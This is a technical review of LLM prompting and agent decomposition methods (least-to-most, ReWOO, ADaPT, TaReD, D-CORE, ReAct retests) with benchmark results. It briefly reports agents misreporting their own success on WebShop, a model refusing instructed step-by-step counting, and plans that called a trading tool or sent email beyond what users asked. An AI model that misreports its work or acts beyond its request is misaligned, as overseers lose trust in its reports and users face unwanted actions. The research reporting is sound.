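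On the length split, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7%, chain-of-thought 16.2% and standard prompting 16.7%. The chain-of-thought prompt contained the same 14 mapping exemplars showing what the words mean, and lacked only the decomposition. In one failed run, the model had to translate "look around right" in a single step and wrote four right turns followed by one look, instead of a look after each turn. The least-to-most version would have translated "look right" first and then repeated the result.

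In the abstract, the authors emphasize that 14 exemplars were enough, while specialized systems had trained on over 15,000 examples. The method also needs the eight decomposition exemplars, which brings the total to 22. The comparison is also less surprising because the authors chose the mapping exemplars to cover the meaning of every kind of SCAN command. The prompt therefore amounted to a short grammar written by people who already knew the rules, while the specialized systems had to infer the rules from data. The experiment shows that a model can apply a grammar it has been given to longer commands when it works in small steps.

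Only 13 test commands failed. In seven, the model treated "after" as "and", and in the other six it miscounted a "twice" or "thrice" that followed "around", for instance by writing nine repetitions instead of 12 (three times four). None of the 13 failures came from splitting the command incorrectly. But even on a task this regular, decomposition depended on the model's ability. With an older model, code-davinci-001, the score fell to 60.7%, and seven of the 20 failures examined involved an incorrect split.

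### Maths problems and questions about texts

The gains were much smaller on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Zhou and colleagues used a simplified version of the method, with both stages in one prompt and a single worked example. The example asks how many apples Elsa and Anna have together if Elsa has 5 and Anna has 2 more than Elsa. The solution first lists two subproblems (how many apples Anna has, and how many they have together) and then answers them in order. The chain-of-thought prompt was the same but without the list.

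| Steps needed | Least-to-most | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.53% | 76.68% |
| 3 | 68.91% | 67.29% |
| 4 | 59.73% | 59.39% |
| 5 or more | 45.23% | 39.07% |
| All problems | 62.39% | 60.87% |

Least-to-most was slightly worse than chain-of-thought on two-step problems, which were no harder than the exemplar, and about six points better on problems with five or more steps. This fits the idea that the method mainly helps with problems harder than the exemplars. So does a test in the appendix, where Zhou and colleagues wrote better prompts for both methods using several problems from GSM8K's training set. Both scores rose, but least-to-most lost its advantage, scoring 68.01% to chain-of-thought's 68.61%. With the new prompts, most test problems needed no more steps than the exemplars.

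Least-to-most improved accuracy more clearly on DROP, a benchmark of questions about short texts. On the questions with numerical answers, it scored 73.42% for passages about American football, compared with 59.56% for chain-of-thought, and 82.45% for the rest, compared with 74.77%. One question asked how many more Mormons than Muslims there were, based on a passage that listed the number of members of many religions. With chain-of-thought, the model used the number of Jewish adherents, 25,000, as the number of Muslims. With least-to-most, it found the numbers of Mormons (93,000) and Muslims (12,000) separately and subtracted correctly.

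Zhou and colleagues examined 20 failures on DROP. Thirteen came from a wrong answer to a subproblem, and four came from splitting the question badly, such as creating a "subproblem" that only reworded it. The other three came from errors in the dataset's labels.

However, the model sometimes gave a correct answer without sound support. One question asked how long after her wedding a woman named Christian Widers died. The model gave the right years, 1580 and 1597, but both times it quoted a sentence from the passage that contains neither year. As with ReAct's thoughts, the written steps can appear to justify an answer when they don't.

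### When the split is the hard part

One limit that Zhou and colleagues describe is that decomposition exemplars don't carry over well from one kind of problem to another, so each new kind of task needs its own. A prompt that shows how to split maths problems does not teach a model to split "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", where the useful subproblems are when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented.

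Splitting a problem can also be difficult within one kind of task. The paper reports, without giving figures, that once a person supplied the split, the model could solve nearly every GSM8K problem it had previously failed. The authors did not find this surprising, because a person who has split a maths problem into parts they can solve has essentially solved it.

Least-to-most prompting helps most when a problem is easy to split but hard to solve in one step. In the last-letter task and SCAN, the split follows from the form of the input, and a short program could produce it. DROP questions usually specify the numbers needed to answer them. In a hard maths problem, the main difficulty is often finding the right intermediate quantity, which the method leaves to the model.

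### The same tasks for newer models

These results are now historical. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored about 93% on GSM8K with no examples in the prompt and only an instruction to think step by step. That leaves little room for a better prompt to improve the score.

Joining last letters is still difficult for small models. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested open models on six-word lists, using step-by-step reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B scored 11.7%, Qwen3-8B 67.5% and LLaMA3-8B 81.0%. Across seven such tasks, they found that accuracy fell as the number of steps grew and that one or two types of error accounted for most of the decline.

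Larger models can have trouble with long lists too. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on two simple lookup tasks. On the harder one, every model scored below 50% with 32 items and below 10% with 100. An agent that can run code can avoid such problems by writing a line or two of Python to join last letters or look up an item in a list of any length.

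SCAN is again used mostly for its original purpose, testing what neural networks learn from training data. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that accuracy on the length split still declined as outputs grew longer, whether the model learned from worked examples or by reinforcement learning. A specialized system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reached 99.6% on the full benchmark, but standard networks trained on SCAN again failed to generalize to longer sequences.

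Newer models often split problems without a special prompt, but not always. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.2 failed or refused to count the 1s in a string one at a time, even when instructed to. It tried to give the total directly and got it wrong. With its internal reasoning switched on, the same model probably counted them reliably. Explicit guidance may therefore still help when a model is likely to skip steps, even easy ones.

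Some developers now train models to decompose problems. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one model to write subquestions that guide another model's reasoning. *D-CORE* (2026) trains reasoning models to split requests that involve tools.

### What explicit decomposition costs

Liu and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on when a separate decomposition stage is still worthwhile. They distinguish implicit decomposition, in which the model splits and solves a problem within one reply (as in chain-of-thought prompting), from explicit decomposition, which uses several calls to the model. Least-to-most prompting is explicit, and it also splits the whole problem into subproblems before solving any of them.

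They did not test least-to-most itself, but their "plan-and-execute" method is a close relative. The model writes a list of subtasks, and the program then has it carry them out one by one with the earlier results in the prompt. The main difference is that there are no exemplars. In a second version, the plan is a graph that records which subtasks depend on which others, so that independent ones can run in parallel. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores out of 100, with the average number of tokens per problem in brackets:

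| Task | Chain-of-thought | Plan as a list | Plan as a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.5 (396) | 92.5 (2,443) | 90.8 (1,943) |
| MATH (competition problems) | 50.1 (890) | 52.1 (10,521) | 48.0 (4,330) |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 86.2 (725) | 82.5 (7,887) | 84.3 (3,857) |
| Story with 5 trivia answers | 49.6 (591) | 62.5 (8,630) | 64.3 (3,432) |
| Story with 10 trivia answers | 51.3 (816) | 54.3 (18,784) | 63.9 (6,596) |
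| HotpotQA, with the text supplied | 63.2 (1,467) | 63.0 (8,255) | 65.2 (6,600) |

On GSM8K, the explicit list used about six times as many tokens as chain-of-thought and scored a point lower. On MATH, it scored two points higher but used about 12 times as many tokens. Explicit decomposition clearly helped only in the story task, where the model has to answer five or ten unrelated trivia questions and work all the answers into one story. With a graph, the score rose by 13 to 15 points, and token use was six to eight times as high. The questions in this task are separate from the start, so the split is again the easy part. The study also included a version of ReAct, but it had no tools and the model wrote the result of each step itself, so its scores are weak evidence about agents.

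Liu and colleagues also propose a way to save money, which gives their paper its title. The model picks a method for the problem, applies it, and rates its confidence in the solution from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, the program tries another method, up to three attempts. On HotpotQA, this nearly matched the graph's score with a quarter of the tokens. But a model's own judgment is a weak guide to when it should decompose. On stories with ten trivia answers, where decomposition mattered most, the approach scored 55.7 against about 64 for the graph, presumably because the model often chose a method that used few tokens and then accepted a poor story.

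Whether splitting a problem or solving its subproblems limits accuracy more depends on the task. When Liu and colleagues used models of different sizes for planning and execution on MATH, a larger executor raised accuracy much more than a larger planner did. In Zhou and colleagues' 2022 experiments on GSM8K, however, a better split written by a person fixed nearly every failure. The two results are compatible because a person who writes the split contributes an understanding of the solution that a somewhat larger planning model may not have, and because MATH subproblems can themselves be difficult. Wrong answers to subproblems also caused most of the DROP failures that Zhou and colleagues examined.

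### What the original method lacks for an agent

As a planning method for agents, least-to-most prompting (2022) is limited because, like chain-of-thought prompting, it has no actions or observations. The model can't look up a missing price or check one it has made up against an outside source.

The third gap is that the list of subproblems never changes. *Reason from Future* (2025) points out that the model writes the list before it has any intermediate results, so the subproblems may be wrong or insufficient. Earlier answers can settle what a later question refers to, as when "that order" comes to mean order B, but they cannot add, remove or reword a question. If order B came in two parcels, one on time and one late, the list would contain no question about which parcel counts, and the model could not add one.

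Zhou and colleagues described prompting as one-way communication, in which people instruct a model without taking its responses into account. They suggested two-way conversations with immediate feedback as a natural next step. Later systems such as ReWOO and ADaPT connect subproblems to tool calls.

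## Decomposition for tool calls in ReWOO and ADaPT

Least-to-most prompting has the model answer every subproblem from its own knowledge or from the prompt. Researchers soon began sending subproblems to tools instead. These methods differ mainly in when the model splits the task: one step at a time, all at once before the first call, or only after an attempt fails.

### Subquestions for a search engine

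Self-Ask, which Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, is one of the simplest of these methods. *Graph Neural Network Enhanced Retrieval for Question Answering of LLMs* (2024) describes a version in which the model writes a follow-up question, answers it using passages from a search, and repeats this until it can answer the original question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Self-Ask doesn't need a specially trained model, unlike a method in which the model must learn to write a marker that triggers a search.

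Press and colleagues had identified a weakness in GPT-3 models that they called the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines it as the share of cases in which a model gets both steps of a two-step question right but the combined question wrong, and found it in newer models too. For example, a model may correctly name a book's author and give that author's birth year, yet give the wrong year if the question names only the book. A follow-up question helps because it turns each step into a separate question.

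*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) generalized the idea. A model writes one subquestion and names a handler for it, which may be another prompt, a further decomposition or an ordinary program such as a search engine. A control program sends the subquestion to the handler and adds the answer to the context, and the model then writes the next subquestion. In one example, the question is which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was made in. The first subquestion is who manufactured it, and the search returns Mack Rides. The second is which country Mack Rides is from, and the answer is Germany.

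The model writes each subquestion after seeing the earlier answers, so the list isn't fixed in advance as it was in least-to-most prompting. Khot and colleagues compared this kind of decomposition with a single search for the whole question, using 300 questions from each of three datasets. Decomposition gave better answers on two datasets. On HotpotQA, it made little difference to Codex but helped a smaller model.

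### ReWOO: every call in advance

Both methods go back to the model after each answer. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, avoided this by having the model write all the tool calls at the start. The name stands for "reasoning without observation", and the system has three parts:

1. **Planner:** in one call, the model writes a list of steps. Each step has a tool call and a placeholder for its result, such as `#E1`.
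2. **Workers:** a program runs the calls in order and replaces each placeholder in a later call with the actual result.
3. **Solver:** in a second call, the model reads the task, the plan and all the results, and writes the answer.

One HotpotQA question asks who made the 1989 comic book whose film version featured the actor Jon Polito. In shortened form, the plan was:

```text
#E1 = Wikipedia[Jon Raymond Polito]
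#E2 = LLM[Which 1989 comic book? Context: #E1]
#E3 = Wikipedia[#E2 film version]
#E4 = LLM[Who made #E2? Context: #E3]
```

`LLM` is a tool that sends a separate question to a language model. The planner wrote the third step before the second step had supplied the title, *The Rocketeer*. The fourth step gave the answer, Dave Stevens. So an earlier result can fill in the arguments of a later call, but it can't change which calls the workers make.

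Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct on six public benchmarks. Both methods used GPT-3.5 and had the same tools, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct. The last column gives the better result from two prompts without tools, a direct question and chain-of-thought.

| Benchmark | ReAct accuracy (tokens) | ReWOO accuracy (tokens) | Best without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.8% (9,795) | 42.4% (1,986) | 41.6% |
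| TriviaQA | 59.4% (4,213) | 66.6% (1,341) | 80.6% |
| GSM8K | 62.0% (1,874) | 62.4% (1,089) | 67.4% |
| StrategyQA | 64.6% (1,686) | 66.6% (1,287) | 64.6% |
| Physics questions | 64.1% (2,163) | 66.0% (1,226) | 62.2% |
| Sports statements | 58.6% (1,720) | 61.3% (854) | 68.0% |

ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct overall, and more than half of that saving came from HotpotQA. The gain in accuracy is less certain. The paper's text gives an average gain of 4.4 percentage points, but the figures in its table average about 2.6. The larger number is probably a relative gain, like the abstract's 4% improvement on HotpotQA, which is 1.6 points. ReAct scored higher on HotpotQA by exact match (32.2% to 30.4%), and the difference on the physics questions is one question out of 53. The results support the conclusion that ReWOO is about as accurate as ReAct and uses far fewer tokens.

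On three of the six benchmarks, the model did better with no tools than with either method. Adding tools that the task didn't need also tended to lower accuracy. Xu and colleagues examined 20 HotpotQA questions that ReWOO answered correctly with two tools but not with seven. On 17 of them, the model misused a tool, for example by looking up a celebrity on the restaurant site Yelp.

The researchers also read 100 failed HotpotQA runs for each method. They found bad reasoning in 76 of ReAct's failures and 51 of ReWOO's. ReAct often switched back and forth between two tools that had both failed, and 18 of its runs hit the model's limit of 4,096 tokens, while none of ReWOO's did. Current agents have far larger context windows and would rarely run out of space on such short tasks, so part of ReWOO's advantage may have disappeared. ReWOO's typical error was to assume that a search would return a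 particular fact. For example, a plan might look up a person and then try to extract their age from a page that didn't give it.

In another test, every tool returned only "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy fell from 40.8% to zero, while ReWOO's fell to 13.2%. ReWOO's correct answers must have come from the model's own knowledge, though Xu and colleagues count this result as robustness. Answering from memory may be acceptable in a quiz, but an agent that can't reach the delivery records should not guess when an order arrived.

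### The token cost of a loop

ReAct uses more tokens because the program sends the whole history to the model again at every step. Suppose the starting prompt has *p* tokens and each step adds *t* tokens of thought, action and observation. The first call sends *p* tokens, the second *p* + *t*, the third *p* + 2*t*, and so on. Over *n* calls, the total input is

*np* + *t*(1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1)) = *np* + *t* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

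If the starting prompt is also *t* tokens long, this simplifies to *t* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2. With 20 calls and 1,000 tokens per step, the model receives 1,000 × 20 × 21 / 2 = 210,000 tokens, although the final prompt has only 20,000. With 40 calls, the total would be 820,000, almost four times as much.

An upfront plan avoids most of this repetition. With the same figures, the planner would receive 1,000 tokens and the solver about 20,000, for a total of 21,000. This assumes that the tools don't call a language model and that the plan takes no more space than ReAct's thoughts and actions. In the HotpotQA experiment, ReAct also had to resend six long exemplars about five times per question, and unlike ReWOO's, those exemplars contained Wikipedia passages.

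Prompt caching, which many providers now offer, reduces the difference. The provider stores its processing of a prompt and reuses it if the next prompt starts with the same text. A ReAct loop suits caching because each new prompt repeats the previous one and adds to the end. In the best case, the model processes 20,000 new tokens and the other 190,000 come from the cache. If a cached token cost a tenth as much as a new one, the input would cost as much as 20,000 + 19,000 = 39,000 new tokens, less than twice the cost of the upfront plan.

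However, caching doesn't remove the quadratic growth. It also stops helping from the point where the program changes earlier text, for instance to summarize old steps. The history still fills the context window, and the agent still needs 20 model calls in a row instead of two. Upfront planning can save further time by running independent calls in parallel. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that does this, LLMCompiler, which writes its plan as a graph of calls and their dependencies.

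### The refund task as an upfront plan

In ReWOO's format, a plan for the refund task (pay back the cheaper order if it was late) could look like this:

| Placeholder | Planned call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `#E1` | `list_orders[]` | A: $40. B: $25. |
| `#E2` | `LLM[Which order is cheaper? #E1]` | B |
| `#E3` | `get_delivery[#E2]` | Promised 3 May, delivered 3 May. |
| `#E4` | `refund[#E2]` | $25 paid back. |

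With this plan, the agent picks the right order and looks up the right dates, but it still issues a wrong refund because no step uses the delivery dates first. The solver reads them at the end and may detect that the order was on time, but by then the shop has paid.

The plan needs the condition "only if late". A step could compare the two dates and return "yes" or "no", with the refund running only after a "yes". ReWOO's format has no conditional steps, because each step contains one call and the workers run them all. A developer would have to either extend the control program, or leave the refund out of the plan and decide on it after the lookups are complete. The second option brings back some of the interleaving that ReWOO was meant to avoid.

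Two of the paper's examples show the same problem. In one, a user asked only for advice on whether any stock was worth buying that day, but the plan ended with a call to a trading tool, which returned no result. In the other, the user wanted to email a professor. The search for an address returned only fragments such as "@fb.com", but the plan passed them to the email tool, which returned "email sent". A ReAct agent would have seen the fragments before it called the email tool, and could have searched again.

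Fixing the calls in advance offers some security, because text in a tool result can't add new ones. But it also means the agent can't drop a call that turns out to be a mistake.

Upfront planning is also a poor fit for tasks that require exploration. Xu and colleagues describe an ALFWorld game in which the agent must put a vase in a safe. The room has 21 drawers, shelves and cabinets, and the planner has no information about where the vase is. Its plan would have to include every possible place, so the plan would always be as long as a step-by-step agent's worst-case search.

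### ADaPT: splitting a task after a failure

Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADaPT*, start from the opposite assumption, that it is hard to know in advance which parts of a task will be difficult. An agent looking for a mug may find it at the first place it checks or at the tenth. ADaPT therefore lets the agent try the whole task first and splits it only if the attempt fails:

1. An executor attempts the task in a ReAct-style loop. It ends by writing "task completed" or "task failed", or stops at a step limit.
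2. If the attempt succeeded, the process ends.
3. If not, a planner splits the task into a few subtasks, usually three to five, and joins them with AND or OR.
4. The control program applies the same procedure to each subtask, down to a maximum depth.

The agent does subtasks joined by AND in order, and all of them must succeed. It tries subtasks joined by OR one at a time until one succeeds. To put a clean mug on a desk, the plan might be to find a mug AND clean it AND put it on the desk. If the executor can't find a mug, the planner splits only that subtask into looking on the countertop OR in the cabinet OR in the drawer. For later subtasks, the executor gets information from successful ones, such as the last successful action, but no description of earlier failures.

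Qi and colleagues place ADaPT in the same group as ReAct because in both, the agent keeps planning while it acts. In ADaPT, unlike in least-to-most prompting, the agent finds out which parts of a task are too hard by trying them.

Prasad and colleagues tested ADaPT with GPT-3.5 on 134 ALFWorld games, 100 WebShop instructions and 200 tasks from TextCraft, a text game they built from Minecraft recipes. In TextCraft, an item may need ingredients that the agent must make first. A beehive, for instance, needs planks and honeycomb. The table gives success rates in percent, each from a single run:

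| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| Plan once, then execute | 43.3 | 17.0 | 27.0 |
| Repeat ReAct, keep the best attempt | 47.8 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Reflexion | 57.5 | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| ADaPT | **71.6** | **44.0** | **52.0** |

In Reflexion, the agent writes notes on a failed attempt and then repeats the whole task. All five methods had a similar budget, with ReAct getting three or four times the usual number of steps. ADaPT made about as many model calls as Reflexion and the repeated ReAct runs, so extra attempts alone don't explain ADaPT's gain.

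The weakness of a fixed plan is clearest on WebShop, where planning once succeeded 17% of the time. Typing the instruction into the search box and buying the first product succeeded 24% of the time.

ADaPT had its largest gain on TextCraft, where the recipes show how to split each task. It succeeded on 78.2% of items two levels deep, compared with 26.9% for ReAct, and on 38.7% of items three levels deep, compared with 1.8%. It also split tasks with deeper recipes into more levels, 2.8 on average compared with 1.9. Decomposition works best when the form of the problem shows where to divide it, as it also does in joining last letters.

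The benefit of decomposition also depends on the executor. On ALFWorld practice games, an executor whose prompt examples covered only basic skills succeeded 3.3% of the time alone and 41.7% with ADaPT. With the original ReAct prompts for each task type, success rates on the test games were 56.7% for ReAct, 63.4% for a single upfront plan and 79.8% for ADaPT. A fixed plan apparently becomes more useful once the executor can handle each step. The planner and executor can also be different models. LLaMA-2-70B's success rate rose from 20.4% to 43.3% when GPT-3.5 did the planning.

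### When the executor misjudges its own success

ADaPT splits a task only if the executor reports a failure. If the executor wrongly reports success, ADaPT doesn't call the planner to split the task.

The paper's main text describes these reports as close to the true results, but an appendix shows that the model overestimated its success. The overestimate was slight on ALFWorld and TextCraft, where success is easy to judge because the agent either has the item or doesn't. On WebShop, where a product can meet some requirements and miss others, the success rate based on the model's own judgement was more than 30 points too high. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that ADaPT therefore sometimes stops when it should have split the task further, and they suggest outside checks as a remedy.

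The refund task has the same weakness. If the executor overlooks the word "cheaper", refunds order A because it was late and writes "task completed", ADaPT would stop there, with $40 wrongly paid. If the executor instead paid a refund that was due but reported a failure, a subtask could pay it again.

Trying a task before splitting it into subtasks is safe only if a failed attempt does no lasting harm. A developer could let the executor retry lookups freely but have a program check every payment, so that the decision to stop or continue doesn't depend only on the model's assessment.

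### TaReD: splitting a task to fit the tools

ADaPT's experiments used a handful of actions, while an agent in a company may have hundreds of tools. Having so many tools makes decomposition harder, because a sensible-looking subtask is useless if no tool can carry it out. Putting every tool description in the prompt takes up space and makes the right tool harder to find. If a program instead picks a small set of tools at the start, it may leave out one the agent needs.

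*TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines task splitting with tool search. Before any task begins, the tools are arranged in a tree, with broad categories at the top and individual tools at the bottom. The agent starts at the top and opens only the branches that look relevant. If the task is simple enough, the agent plans the calls. Otherwise it splits the task along the categories it has found and repeats the process for each part. It reads a tool's exact schema only right before using it.

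For example, to copy a deadline from an email into a to-do app, the agent would find the email and to-do tools and create one subtask for each set. The second subtask would receive the deadline from the first, but not the whole email.

The researchers tested TaReD on the hardest tasks in AppWorld, a simulated environment with nine apps and 457 tools. All methods used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A scenario consists of several variants of the same task and counts as completed only if the agent completes all of them.

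| Method | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve (a fixed upfront plan) | 29.3% | 16% |
| ADaPT | 46.7% | 22% |
| ReAct | 51.3% | 26% |
| TaReD | **69.3%** | **48%** |

The gain of "up to 40 percentage points" reported in the abstract is over the weakest method, and the gain over ReAct is 18 percentage points. ADaPT scored below ReAct here, the reverse of the 2023 result. This may be because the newer model needs less help splitting a task, or because ADaPT was given a poor selection of tools. All three comparison methods received a small set of tools that a model had picked at the start.

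A second experiment points to the tools as the main cause. Mao and colleagues kept TaReD's recursive splitting but changed how the agent learned about tools:

| Tools available to TaReD | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| A fixed set, picked at the start | 51.3% |
| Short descriptions of all 457 | 52.0% |
| A set picked at the start, which the agent can expand | 58.7% |
| The tree of categories | 69.3% |

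With a fixed set of tools, TaReD completed the same number of tasks as ReAct, so recursive splitting brought no gain in completed tasks until the agent could also look for tools as it worked. The researchers found strong evidence that a missing tool had blocked 12% of the tasks, about a quarter of the failures. The experiments don't include ReAct with the category tree, so they can't show how much of the final score depends on splitting.

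With the tree, the agent received, on average, descriptions from only about 7% of the library and full schemas for about 2.5%. But moving through the categories took extra model calls, which can make a run slower.

*HyperAgent* (Zhai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) matches subtasks to tools in more detail. Its graph records which tools' outputs can serve as inputs to other tools, and conditions such as being logged in. Before each subtask, the program checks which inputs are still missing and looks for tools that can produce them. This also raised task completion on AppWorld and reduced redundant tool calls and use of the model.

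### D-CORE: training models to decompose

All the systems so far add decomposition through prompts and control programs. *D-CORE*, from researchers at Alibaba, trains it into the model. The researchers noticed that Qwen3 models handled single requests well but struggled in longer conversations with tools. The models repeatedly reconsidered earlier thoughts at length and rarely divided up the task, which the paper calls "lazy reasoning". A prompt that forced the model to split the task and work through it in order improved the results, which suggested that the model could decompose tasks but often didn't.

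The training has two stages. In the first, the model receives a request with the correct sequence of tool calls, splits the request into subtasks, and reasons through each one. A program joins the pieces into a single example and discards it if it doesn't match the correct calls. The model trains on 40,000 examples that pass this check. This makes its reasoning more orderly but also more uniform, so repeated attempts at a task tend to earn the same reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares attempts, so the model learns little when they all score the same. The second stage therefore uses a modified form that, in such cases, reinforces the words the model was least certain about.

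The main tests were τ-bench and the multi-turn part of BFCLv3, the third version of a widely used function-calling benchmark. Scores are in percent:

| Model | BFCLv3, multi-turn | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| After D-CORE | 63.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.6 | 33.6 |
| After D-CORE | 67.4 | 51.3 |

These gains are large, but they did not produce the best multi-turn scores in the comparison. xLAM2, a family of models trained specifically for tool use, reached 69.1% with 8 billion parameters and 75.0% with 70 billion. D-CORE's 14-billion-parameter model scored higher than both on τ-bench. D-CORE also improved results on benchmarks outside its training data. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, its 8-billion-parameter model rose from 33.0% to 39.6%.

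For the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the multi-turn gain came from the first stage, which alone raised the score to 57.5%. Reinforcement learning without that stage lowered it to 26.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning after the first stage gave a higher multi-turn score (67.4%) than the modified second stage did, but a lower score on τ-bench (45.2%).

The method depends heavily on having the correct calls when it creates the training examples. With correct calls and worked examples of splitting, the model produced usable splits 93.2% of the time, and training on them gave a τ-bench score of 37.1%. With neither, usable splits fell to 73.8% and the score to 20.3%, below the untrained model's 29.0%. When the researchers replaced the correct calls with ones written by a stronger model, Qwen3-Max, 92.8% of splits were usable, but the τ-bench score was only 29.6%, barely above that of the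 untrained model.

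## Does reasoning between actions cause the gains?

In ReAct's original experiments on ALFWorld, a simulated household environment, prompts with thoughts solved more games than prompts without them. But that comparison can't show which property of the thoughts mattered. They might help because they come between actions or because of what they contain. The model may also be mostly copying exemplars that closely resemble the new task.

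In 2024, Verma and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations. They rewrote the examples in ReAct's ALFWorld prompts in twelve ways and kept the rest of the original code.

### Twelve changes to the prompt

A ReAct prompt for ALFWorld contains two solved games of the same type as the new one. If the agent has to heat an apple, for example, both solved games involve heating something.

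The researchers changed the timing of the thoughts by moving all of them in an exemplar to before the first action. They removed details that the agent could not know yet, such as which of several spray bottles it would find. A more general version also removed the names of objects and places, so that "a spraybottle" became "the object".

They changed the content of the thoughts in four ways:

- They replaced each thought with a placebo, a stock prompting phrase that contains no information about the task.
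- They reversed the order of the subtasks in a thought, so that taking the bottle came before finding it.
- They replaced the guidance on what to do next with two failed actions, each followed by the game's message "Nothing happens".
- They added a thought after each failed action to explain why it had failed.

The other six changes made the exemplars less like the new game. In one, the researchers swapped 36 names for synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", while the game kept the original names. Another used a different goal location and included some pointless repeated actions, and a third showed only the shortest solution, with no searching. The last three changed the type of task in the exemplars.

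The two GPT-3.5 models played all 134 test games. To save money, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played only 60, ten of each type. The table gives the percentage of games solved:

| Exemplars in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| All thoughts at the start, without names | 41.0 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
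| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Subtasks in reverse order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Failed actions | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions with explanations | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| Different goal, repeated actions | 30.0 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| One exemplar of each of the six types | 32.0 | too long | 23.3 | 50.0 |
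| One of the two from a different type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both from a different type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

Moving the thoughts to the start raised the scores of all three GPT models by 17 to 20 percentage points. When both exemplars came from a different type of task, no model solved more than 6.6% of the games, although the task types share up to 80% of their actions.

Even exemplars from closely related tasks lowered success. Putting two objects somewhere mostly means putting one object there twice, but exemplars with one object cut GPT-3.5-Instruct's success on the two-object task from 52% to 9%. Heating an object includes putting it in a microwave, yet heating exemplars cut success on simple "put" tasks from 18% to zero.

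Verma and colleagues also measured how often the action right after a thought was invalid. The rate was 40% for GPT-3.5-Instruct, 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 90% for Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model. Haiku's rate is weak evidence about its reasoning because the model could not produce correctly formatted actions in any of the games. Many of the thoughts listed every possible location as the next place to visit.

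The paper concludes that ReAct's performance doesn't come from interleaving reasoning with actions or from the content of the thoughts. It argues that the models succeed by imitating exemplars that are very similar to the task.

### Problems with that conclusion

The results for Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four models with the original prompt, don't fit this conclusion well. No version that changed only the timing or content of the thoughts beat the original. Moving the thoughts to the start lowered Opus's score from 34 games out of 60 to 30, which could easily be chance. The placebo lowered it to 18, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The paper reports this decline but still concludes that content doesn't drive performance, although it apparently did matter for Opus.

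With the original prompt, GPT-4 scored the lowest of the four models, and every change to the thoughts raised its score, including the placebo and the reversed order. The original format probably suited GPT-4 badly. Yao and colleagues wrote it for a model that continues text, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo are chat models. GPT-3.5-Instruct, which does continue text, scored higher than both with the original prompt. So part of the gain from moving the thoughts may have come from avoiding a formatting problem.

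The synonym test's results were also less consistent than the paper's phrase "severe brittleness" suggests. GPT-3.5-Turbo almost stopped solving games, but GPT-4 solved six fewer, Opus solved four fewer, and GPT-3.5-Instruct improved slightly. Similarly, replacing one of the two exemplars with a different type clearly hurt only GPT-3.5-Instruct.

The sharp drop in scores with two unrelated exemplars is the paper's strongest result, since it occurred in all four models. But it can't explain why ReAct beat acting-only prompts in 2022, because both used the same solved games as exemplars. Putting the thoughts at the start doesn't remove the need for similar exemplars. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score in that setup fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both exemplars came from a different task type.

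The experiment also lacks a version that deletes the thoughts and changes nothing else, so it compares different kinds of thoughts but doesn't measure what the models gained from having them. It covers only one household game, as the authors acknowledge. They did not retest the question-answering tasks, where ReAct's thoughts depended on search results.

### Retests with newer models

Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, supplied the missing comparison. They ran the same 134 games with no thoughts, with a thought before every action, and with a plan written only at the first step. They also tested their own method, ReflAct, in which the model must describe its current state in relation to the goal before each action. Success rates are in percent:

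| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | Plan at the first step only | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 60.5 |

Thoughts helped all four models, but on this benchmark it made little difference whether they came between actions or all at the start. This supports the 2024 finding on timing only in a weaker form, since Verma and colleagues had found a large advantage for upfront thoughts with the GPT models.

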